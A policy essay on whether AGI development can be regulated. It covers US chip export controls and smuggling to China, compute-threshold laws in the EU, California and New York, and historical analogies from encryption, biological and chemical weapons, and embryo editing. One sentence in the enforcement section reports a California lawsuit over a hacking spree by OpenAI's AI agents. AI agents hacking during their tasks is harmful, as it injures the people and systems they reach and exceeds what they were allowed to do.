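The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules. In October 2022 it began requiring a license, which it would normally refuse, to sell China any chip that was both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections, and sold them to China legally. The bureau banned those a year later, and Nvidia designed the much slower H20. The rules have kept changing:

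| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits cover the A800 and H800, and foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licenses |
| January 2025 | A "diffusion rule" extends chip licensing to most of the world; the Trump administration drops it in May |
| April–July 2025 | The United States restricts the H20, then allows it again |
| September–November 2025 | A rule extends restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, but lasts only six weeks |
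| January 2026 | Chinese buyers can get the H200, a much faster chip, if the bureau approves each sale |
| November 2026 | New limits cover data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies, and chip sales to five more countries need licenses |

Some of these reversals were concessions in trade talks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the affiliates rule until November 9, 2026. In return, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, China suspended its new export controls on rare earths, which American manufacturers need. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave a similar reason for letting Nvidia sell to China again.

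The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) covers chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000. This score is how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000. The limit in 2022 was 4,800.

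To have an application considered, the seller must show that American customers won't have to wait longer for their orders. Shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the seller must give the government a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Sales that pass through a third country don't qualify, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

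Few chips have entered China this way. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that about 40,000 H200s had arrived by November 2026. This is partly because China's government wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. It had already restricted imports of the H20 after the United States allowed its sale to China again.

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries, generally legally as long as the chips' owner wasn't Chinese. The November 2026 rule is meant to stop them from training advanced models on chips rented this way. Data centers and chip exporters must now investigate who owns or controls their customers (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licenses, because Lutnick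 considers smuggling through those countries especially likely. The rule came out the week President Trump was due to visit China. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes an administration divided over chip sales.

### How many chips smugglers moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's AI compute but about 3% of the world's.

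Epoch AI reached this estimate in two ways and combined the results. It first added up the chips that indictments and news reports said smugglers had diverted in 2024 and 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it because it assumed investigators and journalists had found roughly a quarter of the smuggling. That gave a median of 530,000.

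Epoch AI also estimated sales inside China, where trading these chips is legal and dealers look for customers fairly openly. For 2024, it assumed that 38 to 150 dealers each sold 204 to 12,000 chips. After doing similar calculations for 2025 and allowing for chips that bypass dealers, it reached a median estimate of 700,000 chips.

The two results are close, but both are very uncertain. Nobody knows what share of chip smuggling gets detected, so Epoch AI based its assumption partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Also, two cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total, and one of them is seriously disputed.

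That disputed case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Chinese companies. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's data centers in late 2025, at the US government's request, it couldn't find about 50,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of them, but it didn't say how many it had found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them. Shilov (2026) reports in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* that they may still be able to buy weaker chips.

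The other large case has gone further in court. In March 2026, U.S. prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro with smuggling AI servers to China. A little-known company in Bangkok reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of them. Grunewald notes that those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and that all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Prosecutors in Singapore accuse the chief executive of Aperia, an official Nvidia partner, of running a smuggling operation. He has pleaded not guilty.

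According to Grunewald, in most of these cases an obscure company ordered far more chips than its business could need and got them anyway. A regulator could have noticed such orders without monitoring any engineers. But the export rules didn't require anyone to track each chip's location after its sale, which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require.

Trade statistics offer a separate check on the smuggling estimates. China records where imported goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that goes through Malaysia appears only in China's figures for trade with Taiwan. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China. Some of these are ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but those that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average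 of $350,000–450,000 each, the price of an AI server. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found a similar gap between China's and Malaysia's figures. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion going to China.

Nanos and colleagues, who sell data on the chip industry, estimate the power demand of restricted Nvidia chips in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts by late 2026. That would power about 1.1 million H100s if each needs 1.4 kilowatts, twice what the chip itself draws. Their estimate is consistent with Epoch AI's if smuggling continued through 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in May that enforcement had caught some smugglers but had not stopped the smuggling.

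Some of the chips may have reached leading Chinese developers. Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, though Moonshot disputes the documents. Universities on the American blacklist also got Nvidia chips, according to purchasing records described in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026).

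The November 2026 rule had effects within weeks. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Data center owners with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips, and banks paused related loans. This supports the claim that a few companies control the supply of chips. It also suggests that these companies could have checked their customers more carefully before the rule.

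### Chips made in China

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, produced 800,000 in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. The Ascend 950, its flagship for 2026, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's output for 2026 comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

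Huawei's main problem is getting enough high-bandwidth memory. Its best chip in 2025 used processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, much of it stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made for it that year, its output would reach only about 11%. American controls also keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer can't make transistors as small as TSMC's.

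These limits on memory and machines may matter more than the limits on finished chips. A smuggled lithography machine would let China make many chips, not just add one to its stock. The machines are also much harder to smuggle than chips because they are huge, need constant maintenance and come from one company.

### How much less compute China has

China has much less AI compute than the United States. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI compute made since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the compute available to Chinese companies, including chips they rent abroad, and got 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about an eighth of the world's total. A second ChinaTalk analysis estimated how much compute Chinese AI services need and got almost the same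 number.

Individual sites differ as much as the national totals do. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate from satellite images that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the United States. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

It is harder to say how much of this gap the controls caused. In 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and other restricted countries had been providing 20–25% of its data center revenue. If China's share of the world's chips had stayed near that level, that share would be about twice what it is now. But American companies have since spent enormous sums on AI, so China's share would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. China's government also turned away some chips that the United States was willing to sell.

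In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the controls are working and should stay. The H200 is the most powerful AI chip the United States has approved for sale to China. The Institute for Progress made a similar case against selling China the B30A, a newer chip more than 12 times as powerful as the H20. It expected such sales to let Chinese developers build AI supercomputers as powerful as American ones at a similar cost.

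The controls also gave Chinese chipmakers customers they might not have won otherwise. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips as the government pushed data centers to buy them. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic chips will take nearly 90% of the Chinese market for high-end AI chips in 2026, and says that the restrictions sped up China's efforts to supply its own chips.

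However, Chinese companies could have 90% of their home market mainly because Nvidia sells almost nothing there, so a large share doesn't necessarily mean a large supply. China also wanted its own AI chips before the United States restricted any, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018. The controls probably made Chinese chipmakers grow faster but left China with fewer chips in total for at least several years.

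Export controls have done less to keep Chinese models behind. China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States, according to Epoch AI's customs figures. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, better methods make up a 7-fold difference in about 10 months. At the slower rate that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, this takes nearly two years. Despite China's large disadvantage in chips, its models have so far trailed American ones by seven months on average. Comparing the compute gap with this lag is crude, because both countries use much of their compute to run models rather than train them.

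Chinese developers have kept up partly by renting chips abroad. A forecast made before the November 2026 rule, relayed by ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), put the compute they rent at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than Huawei's output for the year, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, argues that Chinese companies stayed close with smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, and that American officials and companies moved against all three in November 2026. If China's lag grows over the next year or two, that will be the best evidence yet that chip controls can delay a country's AI development.

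### What DeepSeek shows

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it had trained in about two months on 2,048 H800s. The company put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. Many people concluded that chip controls had failed, or had even helped China by forcing its engineers to be more efficient.

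The H800 was legal when Nvidia sold it. It calculates as fast as an H100 and differs mainly in its slower connections. DeepSeek's engineers made up for much of what the export rule had taken away by setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication. DeepSeek's success shows how a company can work around a badly chosen limit, but it is little evidence of what a developer could do without good chips.

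DeepSeek also had an early start because it grew out of High-Flyer, an investment fund that used AI to trade. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, High-Flyer had 1,000 AI chips by 2019 and later built two data centers. At the time, only four other Chinese companies had as many chips, all of them large technology companies. So DeepSeek's researchers gained much of their experience on hardware that High-Flyer had bought before the controls began.

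Scarcity probably made DeepSeek more careful with its compute. But compute is also one of American developers' largest expenses, and the methods DeepSeek publishes help them too.

DeepSeek's experience suggests that the chip shortage hurt the company. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, and that money had never been the problem. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that the company still ran its models mostly on Western hardware.

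The most important number for the argument about AGI is probably 2,048, the number of slightly weakened chips that one company used to come within months of the frontier. It did so by building on what others had shown to be possible. Export controls that leave a country with hundreds of thousands of chips can't prevent that, though they may limit how many companies can do it and how many users they can serve.

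### Compute thresholds in three laws

The compute thresholds apply to developers at home as well as abroad, and don't limit how many chips anyone can buy. The European Union's AI Act came first, followed by California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act:

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California |
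| Main duties | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
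| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Under the EU law, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that the model is not dangerous. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users.

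The Commission's guidelines let developers estimate their compute in two ways. They can multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved, or they can approximate it as six operations per parameter per token. Both methods are simple enough that a developer is unlikely to cross the threshold without knowing it. But the developer supplies the numbers, and the Commission has no independent count of the developer's chips.

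By June 2025, Epoch AI had found more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP, from a much smaller number of developers. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning projected in 2025 that 103 to 306 models would exceed that threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. The two American state laws cover fewer companies because of their revenue test. Neither law names the companies, but fewer than ten probably meet the test, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

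A regulator that wants to reach the builders of the largest models needs to deal with perhaps a dozen companies, most of which widely publicize their new models. That is a manageable number, so a rule can work even though many people can contribute to building AI.

The thresholds miss some capable models, though, and will miss more as methods improve. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took less than half the compute of the EU threshold and a twenty-fifth of California's. Under California's law, a state agency must recommend updates to the definitions each year, and the Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law.

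### Enforcement so far

There has been little enforcement, mostly because the laws are new. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026. It can also demand documents, test models itself, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 would delay other parts of the Act, mainly the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, but would not change the compute threshold.

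California's first public dispute began in February 2026, when the Midas Project, an outside group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own published framework called for. OpenAI denied it. The accusation was possible only because companies now have to publish such frameworks and follow them. Johnson also reported that California had sued OpenAI over a hacking spree by its AI agents in the summer of 2026. That suit may rely on laws other than SB 53, and it came after the hacking had taken place.

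The state laws could also lose force. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers still have to comply unless Congress or a court intervenes.

None of the three laws forbids a training run, however large. The legislature's original version of the RAISE Act would have stopped a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of serious harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law. The EU can take a dangerous model off the market, which is the strongest power in any of these laws. But that doesn't stop the developer from keeping the model, using it in its own research or selling it elsewhere.

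### The White House accord

The newest American measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with no legal force that President Trump and a group of AI companies signed on September 29, 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?*, so the accord is not specifically about AI that surpasses people.

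Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors a month before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. It is too early to know whether the audits will find problems.

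The accord involves only six companies, but they include most of the leading American developers and the company that designs most AI chips. It leaves out Chinese developers, and a company can abandon its commitments without breaking any law.

### What a stricter regime could learn

Export controls have faced three problems that a treaty might solve. China's government never agreed to the controls, the resale of smuggled chips is legal there, and nobody kept a register of chips after they were sold. If China and the United States both wanted a treaty to succeed, they could fix all three, and smugglers would then probably move a much smaller share of the world's chips.

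Losing track of even a small share of chips could defeat a regime meant to prevent dangerous training everywhere. The 50,000 chips that Nvidia couldn't find at Megaspeed are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. If one developer had all of them, it could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 26 days. That loss is a minor problem for a policy meant to keep China's compute well below America's, but it could be disastrous for a ban on large training runs, and inspectors might not find out for a year.

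The threshold laws offer only limited evidence about how a ban would work. Developers report their large training runs because reporting takes little effort and they want to sell the models. If passing 10^25 FLOP meant they had to stop, some would be tempted to understate their compute, split a run into parts or train in secret. Regulators would then need to count chips and check how they are used, which none of these laws requires.

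The political record is the most worrying for a long halt. In four years the United States tightened its chip rules, designed a worldwide system and dropped it, traded away one restriction for minerals, allowed sales of a much faster chip and then tightened the rules again. China's government also changed its mind and turned down chips it could have bought. These changes happened even though the controls cost American companies only part of their sales. An agreement to halt AI development would cost them far more, and both governments would have to keep to it for many years.

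## What happened when other widely held knowledge was regulated

The argument that AGI development can't be regulated rests on a more general claim that governments can't control knowledge once many people have it. Export controls on AI chips are too recent and too mild to test that claim. Before those controls, governments had already tried to regulate encryption, biological weapons, chemical weapons and the editing of human embryos. Thousands of people had the relevant knowledge in each case, but the results varied widely.

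### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s it was almost entirely a military technology. Then IBM developed DES, a cipher that the US government adopted as a civilian standard in 1977. Academics also invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted a rule for cryptography research similar to the born-secret rule for nuclear weapons. It hoped an expert committee would recommend legal restraints, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication.

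Diffie and Landau (2005) write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the government had more success with products. (Whitfield Diffie was one of the inventors of public-key cryptography.) The law classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed an export license that named each foreign customer. No law restricted encryption inside the United States. But a typical American computer company made more than half of its sales abroad, and making a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else was expensive. The export rules therefore weakened encryption at home too.

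The rules came to measure encryption strength by the length of the key. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about a trillion, possible values. Diffie and Landau write that a personal computer in 1992 could try them all in about a month. A 56-bit key has 2^16, or about 65,000, times as many values, so the same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. A fixed key length had the same weakness as a fixed compute threshold, because technical progress kept reducing the protection that a key of that length provided.

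The government relaxed the rules in steps, most of which the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001) describes:

| Date | What American companies could export |
| --- | --- |
| 1992 | Keys of up to 40 bits, with quick approval for two algorithms |
| Late 1996 | 56-bit keys, if the company promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys |
| 1998 | 56-bit keys without that promise, after a one-time review |
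| January 2000 | Keys of any length to most customers, after a one-time review |
| October 2000 | The same to 23 friendly countries, including their governments, generally without a waiting period |

Even under the rules of January 2000, the government could review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armies, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

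Licensing worked on companies that shipped products, but it failed to stop people who gave software away. In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). Its keys were far longer than the rules allowed, and it soon spread around the world. Customs officials investigated him for three years, and prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without explaining why, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted*. By then MIT Press had published PGP's entire source code, the program's human-readable text, as a $55 book in a font that computers could scan. The government never said whether the book needed a license.

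Zimmermann explained why he released PGP in the *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a statement for another programmer's lawsuit. A Senate bill had called for "trap doors" that would let the government read encrypted messages, and he wanted Americans to have PGP before it became illegal. The threat of regulation led him to release the software that did most to defeat that regulation. A proposed ban on open-weight models could likewise lead a developer who objected to it to release a powerful model and undermine the ban.

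Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, filed the lawsuit. The State Department had told him he needed a license to publish his paper about the program, its source code, or even instructions in plain English. After he sued, the department dropped its claim over the paper. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three judges on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the licensing rules for source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Officials could refuse a license on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, and the applicant couldn't appeal to a court. The rules also let Bernstein print his code on paper but not put it on a disk.

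This ruling never became a binding precedent. The court withdrew it that September so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before they did. In 2000 another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it said national security might outweigh that protection. The Bernstein ruling protected source code because programmers write it for other people to read. AI training code fits that description, while a model's parameters are billions of numbers that nobody can read. Bernstein's argument is therefore stronger against a ban on publishing AI methods than against a ban on releasing models.

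*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 about a year and a half earlier. At least 167 of them used strong encryption. A group that opposed the export rules partly funded the survey, which did not measure how many people used the products. Still, it shows that foreign customers no longer depended on American companies for encryption. By the time the Clinton administration gave in, a bill to relax the rules also had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, more than half its members.

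Diffie and Landau conclude that the export controls prevented the widespread use of cryptography for forty of the fifty years they were in force. This overstates their effect, since few people outside governments wanted encryption for most of that time. The controls probably had their largest effect in the 1980s and early 1990s, when demand was growing and American companies still dominated the market. They delayed the use of encryption by perhaps a decade, but didn't stop researchers from learning and publishing encryption methods.

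### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Microbiologists all over the world have some of the relevant knowledge, and vaccine makers and hospitals use much of the same equipment. The treaty allows their work unless it is for weapons. It has no inspectors. Members voluntarily report on their own activities, and any member can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation of itself.

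The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention at about the same time as it expanded its own weapons program. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to expand to between 1969 and 1971. Soviet biology was then far behind the West's, and some scientists promoted military uses of genetic engineering to get money for their field. At its peak the program employed 25,000 to 32,000 people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons*. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants, many of them under an apparently civilian pharmaceutical organization called Biopreparat.

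An anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in 1979 killed at least 66 people, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty. Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the program was only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992, but Zilinskas reports that high-level officials under Vladimir Putin have denied it.

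This weakens the case for relying on whistleblowers. In the earlier example from Baker and colleagues, each member of a secret project had a 1% chance of reporting it. At that rate, Biopreparat's 25,000 employees would almost certainly have exposed it. But the program, founded in 1973, kept its secret for about 16 years. If it had an even chance of lasting that long, and employees acted independently, each had only about a 1 in 36,000 chance of exposing it in that time. Soviet citizens could rarely travel abroad, about half of Biopreparat's staff worked on cures and antidotes, and even its managers didn't know about the highest-level decisions. Some governments could impose such conditions on an AI project, though a company in California couldn't.

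Most other countries appear to have stayed out of biological weapons. CBW Events (2026), which reports on the treaty's meetings, says these weapons spread less widely than many commentators had feared and gives the convention much of the credit. A second explanation is that the weapons are hard to make. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) found that intangible factors, such as expertise and organization, constrained large programs as well as those of South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Secrecy added to the difficulty by limiting how knowledge spread within a program. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book of the same name, which draws on interviews with American and Soviet weapons scientists, concludes that such programs rarely achieved the expected results, however much they spent.

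*Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production site in Kazakhstan, similarly found that money, recipes and equipment were not enough without the experience of the people who had worked there. Isolation would probably hurt a hidden AI project less, because programmers can copy working code exactly, whereas living organisms behave unpredictably.

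A third explanation is that most armies didn't want biological weapons. The United States gave up its program in 1969, before the convention existed. Since all three factors probably contributed, the convention's record is only modest evidence that a treaty without inspections can work.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have tried for decades to add verification. Daley attributes the failure of earlier negotiations partly to disputes over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls. In a new round of talks, negotiators had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5% of the text by August, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The text sets out what future discussions of verification should cover, so inspections would still be a long way off. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is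 Working to Keep Up* (2026) notes that countries still disagreed about limits on the transfer of materials and technology. The last session begins on December 7, 2026.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has far stronger enforcement. Chemists have known how to make such weapons for more than a century, and ordinary factories use some of the same ingredients. The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Members must declare their weapons, former weapons plants and many civilian chemical plants. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects declared sites, and before the pandemic it visited about 240 industrial sites a year.

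Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, mostly Russian and American, and all of it had been destroyed by July 2023. All but four countries have joined the treaty. The chemical industry helped because it had no market for these weapons and wanted to keep trading freely.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been less effective against undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013, after a nerve agent attack near Damascus killed hundreds, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later blamed its government for further attacks. After that government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that the program might have involved more than 100 sites, of which Syria had declared fewer than 30. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. The next year, someone used Novichok, a nerve agent of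 Soviet origin, against a former Russian spy in England. Britain blames Russia, which denies responsibility. In July 2026, Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention could have demanded a challenge inspection in Syria or Russia, but none did. A country that demands one may have to reveal its intelligence, and if inspectors find nothing, its rival looks innocent. A right to demand inspections of any site under an AI agreement could go unused for the same reasons.

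Narrow wording can also defeat a rule, as it did with chemical weapons. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), note that the treaties in force before the First World War banned poison gas only in projectiles. Germany released its gas from canisters. Members of the modern Chemical Weapons Convention had to add Novichok agents to its schedules of controlled chemicals in 2019, after the agents were used in an attack in England. An AI agreement that covered only training compute would leave a similar gap.

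### Edited human embryos

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and the resulting child can pass the change on to descendants. It became much easier after 2012, when researchers published a gene-editing method called CRISPR. Thousands of laboratories use CRISPR, and fertility clinics around the world know how to create and implant embryos. Many countries allow some research on edited embryos but forbid using one to start a pregnancy. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found relevant policies in 96 of 106 countries. Seventy-five of the 96 prohibited such pregnancies, though five of those 75 made exceptions, and none of the 96 explicitly allowed them.

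Ethics committees review experiments, some governments license clinics, and scientists who break the rules on editing human embryos risk their careers, but no international body checks compliance. Even so, in November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known about his plans, and some had advised against them, but none had warned the public.

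More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within about a day. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison, fined him three million yuan (about $430,000), and convicted two of his collaborators. By then a third child had been born. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. In 2019 a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said he wanted to do something similar, but the Russian health ministry called it premature, and no birth followed.

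Only three children with edited genomes are publicly known, even though many people could produce more. Others may exist, since parents could easily keep such a birth private. The low number also reflects limited demand. Most couples who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can have a clinic test their embryos and choose a healthy one, which is less risky than editing. Demand could grow if editing became safer or could add traits that parents wanted. In 2025 the American company Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, and three gene therapy organizations called for a ten-year moratorium.

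### How AGI development compares

Five features seem to matter in these cases. AGI development is unusually easy to control by some of them and unusually hard by others:

| Feature | Encryption | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Edited embryos | AGI development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical input to track | None | Hard to track | Listed chemicals | Only ordinary supplies | Advanced chips, for large runs |
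| Visible activity | Almost none | Little | Some, at large plants | Little before a birth | Large data centers, but not small experiments |
| Few suppliers | Briefly | No | No | No | Yes, for chips |
| Benefit from breaking the rule | Large | Small for most countries | Small for most countries | Small so far | Potentially enormous |
| Condemnation by the profession | None; many experts opposed the rule | Strong, but many Soviet scientists took part | Strong | Strong | Divided |

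Of the five features, the benefit from breaking the rule best matches the results. Encryption was the only one of the four cases with a large and growing market, and its controls collapsed. The biological weapons ban had almost no means of enforcement but very few known violators. Lamberth and Scharre reach a similar conclusion from a longer history of arms control. They point out that governments have widely given up chemical weapons but not nuclear ones, even though nuclear weapons are far more horrible, because nuclear weapons are much more useful to them. However, four cases are too few to separate the effects of five features. Encryption controls may also have collapsed because there was no physical input to track and the profession largely opposed them.

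AGI development looks worse than all four on this feature. Companies already earn billions of dollars a year from frontier models, and an AGI that could do most jobs would be worth far more. No company stood to earn much from nerve agents, and He Jiankui was sent to prison for his experiment. The low number of violators in these fields is therefore weak evidence that AI developers would obey a ban. The military benefit could be larger too. Daley points out that some nuclear arms treaties depended on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal, while a country that expected AI to give it a lasting monopoly on power would have little reason to accept monitoring.

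The encryption rules restricted what customers wanted to buy. A ban limited to superintelligence would let companies keep selling their existing AI systems, which would reduce the temptation somewhat. But investors in frontier AI are paying largely for what future models might do, so they would still lose a great deal.

The suppliers for AGI development look easier to control than those in any of the four cases in the table, and for now its physical inputs look at least as easy to control as those for chemical weapons. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, whereas thousands of plants handle chemicals that could go into weapons. Nuclear weapons are closer to AI because they combine great military value with a scarce material, and controls on that material have helped keep the number of nuclear powers small. None of the four cases has that combination, so we can't learn from them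 whether good control of chips would make up for an enormous reward for cheating.

Encryption is the best guide to what happens after a method or model becomes public. PGP needed no special hardware to run and could be copied for free. The same is true of a small open-weight model, and a government that tried to recall one would probably have no more success than the officials who investigated Zimmermann had in stopping the spread of PGP. Encryption is a much poorer guide to frontier training, which requires tens of thousands of chips, whereas PGP could be written on an ordinary computer.

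AI researchers have not condemned AGI development the way biologists condemned He's experiment. Some of the best known, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but thousands of others are paid to work toward AGI. If most of the profession saw this work as disgraceful, recruiting people for it would be harder and colleagues would be more likely to report it. But the example of the Soviet biologists shows that professional disapproval would be an unreliable restraint where a government offers money, secrecy and prestige.

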